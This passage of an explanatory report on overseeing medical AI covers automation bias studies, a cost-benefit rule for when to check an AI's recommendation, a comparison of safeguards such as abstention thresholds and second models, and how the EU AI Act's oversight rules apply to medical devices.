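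There is less evidence of this kind for language models. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 visits. A model read the clinician's notes in the background and interrupted only when it found a possible serious mistake. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The study found no clear difference in how patients fared, and OpenAI has an interest in the result.

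These successes are consistent with the experiments with planted errors, because whether advice helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose inexperienced mammogram readers would be right 75% of the time on their own (an invented figure). In Dratsch's experiment, such readers were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, an AI that is right with probability *p* gives them an accuracy of 79.7*p* + 19.8(1 − *p*) percent, which exceeds 75% only if *p* is above about 0.92. In the last 40 cases of the experiment, *p* was 0.70.

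### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule is to check a recommendation when

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is right, *d* the chance that the check finds an error if there is one, *L* the loss from acting on an error, and *c* the cost of the check. The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. This assumes that an error does no harm once somebody has found it, and that checking never turns a right recommendation into a wrong one.

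Suppose a clinic uses AI to suggest prescriptions. An error costs $1,000 on average, and a check costs $10 of staff time and finds 80% of errors. If *p* is 0.95, the check prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $40 of losses on average, so it is well worth doing. If *p* is 0.99, it prevents only $8. The break-even point is

*p* = 1 − *c*/(*dL*) = 1 − 10/800 = 0.9875

The rule goes wrong if the clinic misjudges *p* for a particular kind of case. Suppose the AI makes 500 recommendations for cases that look easy to a doctor and 500 for cases that look hard, with 25 errors in each group. The staff know the overall error rate, but they assume that the AI finds the same cases easy as they do, so they expect one error among the easy-looking cases and 49 among the others.

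| Cases | Assumed *p* | Real *p* | Assumed value of a check | Real value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look easy | 0.998 | 0.95 | $1.60 | $40 |
| Look hard | 0.902 | 0.95 | $78.40 | $40 |

The staff check only the hard-looking cases. Skipping the other 500 saves $5,000 at $10 per check, but checking them would find 20 of their 25 errors and prevent $20,000 of losses. The staff are right about the AI's overall accuracy and apply the rule correctly, but they end up $15,000 worse off than if they had checked every case.

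Real models probably fall between the two columns. On the Japanese exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.4% of the easy questions right and 93.2% of the difficult ones, so difficulty helped predict its errors there. But even with a 1.6% error rate on easy questions, a check would be worth $12.80 in this example, which is more than it costs.

The chance of an error can also be highest where the loss is greatest. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) had clinicians write five difficult scenarios with 184 scoring criteria. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met only 32% to 42% of the criteria that the clinicians considered critical, but 80% to 90% of the least important ones. Five scenarios are too few to establish a general pattern, and critical points may be harder to get right. But if the pattern holds more widely, a hospital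 that multiplies the average error rate by the average loss will underestimate its expected loss and check too little.

The rule determines only whether a particular check is worth its cost, not whether it's safe to act on the recommendation. If *p* is 0.9 but the check finds only 5% of errors, it prevents $5 of expected losses, which is less than its $10 cost. Acting on the recommendation still carries an expected loss of $100, so the clinic needs a better check or should make the decision without the AI.

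### Which safeguards find the error

Hospitals often count on the doctor to catch the AI's mistakes and on the AI to catch the doctor's. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on this. So *d* in the rule may be much lower than a hospital assumes, and the usual reasons would be that the reviewer shares the AI's blind spot or has stopped paying attention.

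| Safeguard | If the reviewer shares the blind spot | If the reviewer is tired |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with easy and paired cases | Fails if nobody thinks to include the relevant case | Not affected, because testing comes before use |
| Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer | Fails | Becomes less reliable |
| Letting the AI abstain below a threshold | Fails if the AI is confidently wrong | Works, but a tired person gets the cases it passes on |
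| Automatic checks of facts and units | Work for errors that someone has programmed them to find | Work if they block the action, less well if they only warn |
| A second model | Helps only if that model doesn't share it too | Works if someone acts on the disagreement |
| Monitoring after release | Works if it records what happened to patients | Works if the records don't depend on the reviewer |

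Testing is the only way to find out what *p* is for cases that look easy. Paired cases like those in CORE-100 also reveal needless caution. But high stakes require very large tests. If a model makes no errors on *n* randomly chosen cases, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/*n*. Skipping the clinic's $10 check is justified only if the error rate is below 1.25%, and showing that it is takes about 240 cases without an error. If a mistake cost $1 million instead of $1,000, it would take about 240,000. For decisions like that, planning to check every time is more realistic than trying to prove that checks are unnecessary.

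Doctors who judge a case before they see the AI's answer have their own judgement to compare it with. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied trainee radiologists who rated mammograms first and then saw the AI's output. They changed ratings about as often because the AI had pointed out something they had missed as because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. So an independent first judgement doesn't stop people from deferring afterwards, but it leaves a record of the disagreement that a colleague can look into. It also raises *c* to the cost of doing the whole task without AI, and it doesn't help when a misleading case leads the doctor and the AI to the same mistake.

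With an abstention threshold, the model passes a case to a person when its confidence is too low. The clinic could set the threshold at the break-even point of 0.9875. This works only if the model is well calibrated in that range, and the confident wrong diagnoses on the RadLE radiology cases suggest that many models aren't. Training can improve calibration, but it may not help with cases the model has misunderstood.

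Automatic checks have a longer record in medicine. A program with a table of maximum doses can stop a prescription for 5 milligrams of a drug that doctors give in micrograms, and it is equally reliable at any hour. In 1998 David Bates and colleagues found that serious medication errors fell by 55% at a Boston hospital after doctors began entering prescriptions into a computer that checked them. The study didn't involve language models, but the same program can check a prescription from any source. It can't detect that a correct dose of a permitted drug has been prescribed for the wrong disease.

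Warnings are weaker than blocks because people get used to dismissing them. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were probably irrelevant, and frequent false alarms lead people to ignore real ones too.

Using other models to check an AI's recommendations showed promise in one trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 doctors trained in using AI on six cases, with deliberate errors in three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial can't separate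 the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark score.

A bigger problem with generalising from it is that researchers planted these errors, so the other three models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Models that learn from similar data are more likely to share their natural errors. In the exam study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, all twelve models missed the same 107 of 3,076 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote among them was right 88.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 88.3% of the time. If twelve models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right on about 98% of questions. Some of the 107 questions may have wrong answer keys, but that can't account for such a large difference. On the car wash question, a second model would often have repeated the first one's mistake.

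Monitoring after release can find problems that no one thought to test for, including ones that a software update introduces, as happened with Waymo's cars and school buses. But it works slowly. Suppose a hospital audits 500 recommendations a month and normally finds five errors. If it raises the alarm at ten, it will get a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the error rate doubles, it will still have an almost 50% chance of missing the change each month. The share of recommendations that doctors accept is easy to measure, but it is an unreliable sign of accuracy because it also rises when doctors stop checking.

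Reviewer fatigue is a plausible danger that these trials didn't measure. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the trial in Pakistan, mentions long shifts and declining vigilance as possible reasons why doctors accept bad advice. The participants did six cases in one sitting, whereas a reviewer in a hospital might see 99 good recommendations for every bad one. Radiologists apparently came to trust a fictitious AI after just ten correct suggestions in a row. A more accurate AI may therefore lower *d* as it raises *p*. If *d* in the clinic example fell from 0.8 to 0.1, a check at *p* = 0.95 would prevent $5 of losses instead of $40.

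### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

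Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output and still did worse when the advice was wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A company can warn a hospital about automation bias, but the hospital decides how many cases a doctor reviews in an hour. The Act's article on oversight requires measures in proportion to the system's risks. This leaves room for stronger measures, such as having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's advice, but the article doesn't prescribe them for medicine.

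None of this is binding yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

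Article 14 won't cover all medical uses of AI either. A lawyer quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems* says it applies to AI medical devices that need approval from an independent assessor, which are roughly those of medium risk and above. Software that analyses scans to diagnose disease is an example. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't offer for medical purposes probably wouldn't be covered, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

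The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting the devices from nearly all of the AI Act, according to Hogan Lovells. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee backed removing requirements that duplicate existing medical device law. The committee also wants the Commission to write separate rules for medical AI, and hospitals to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.
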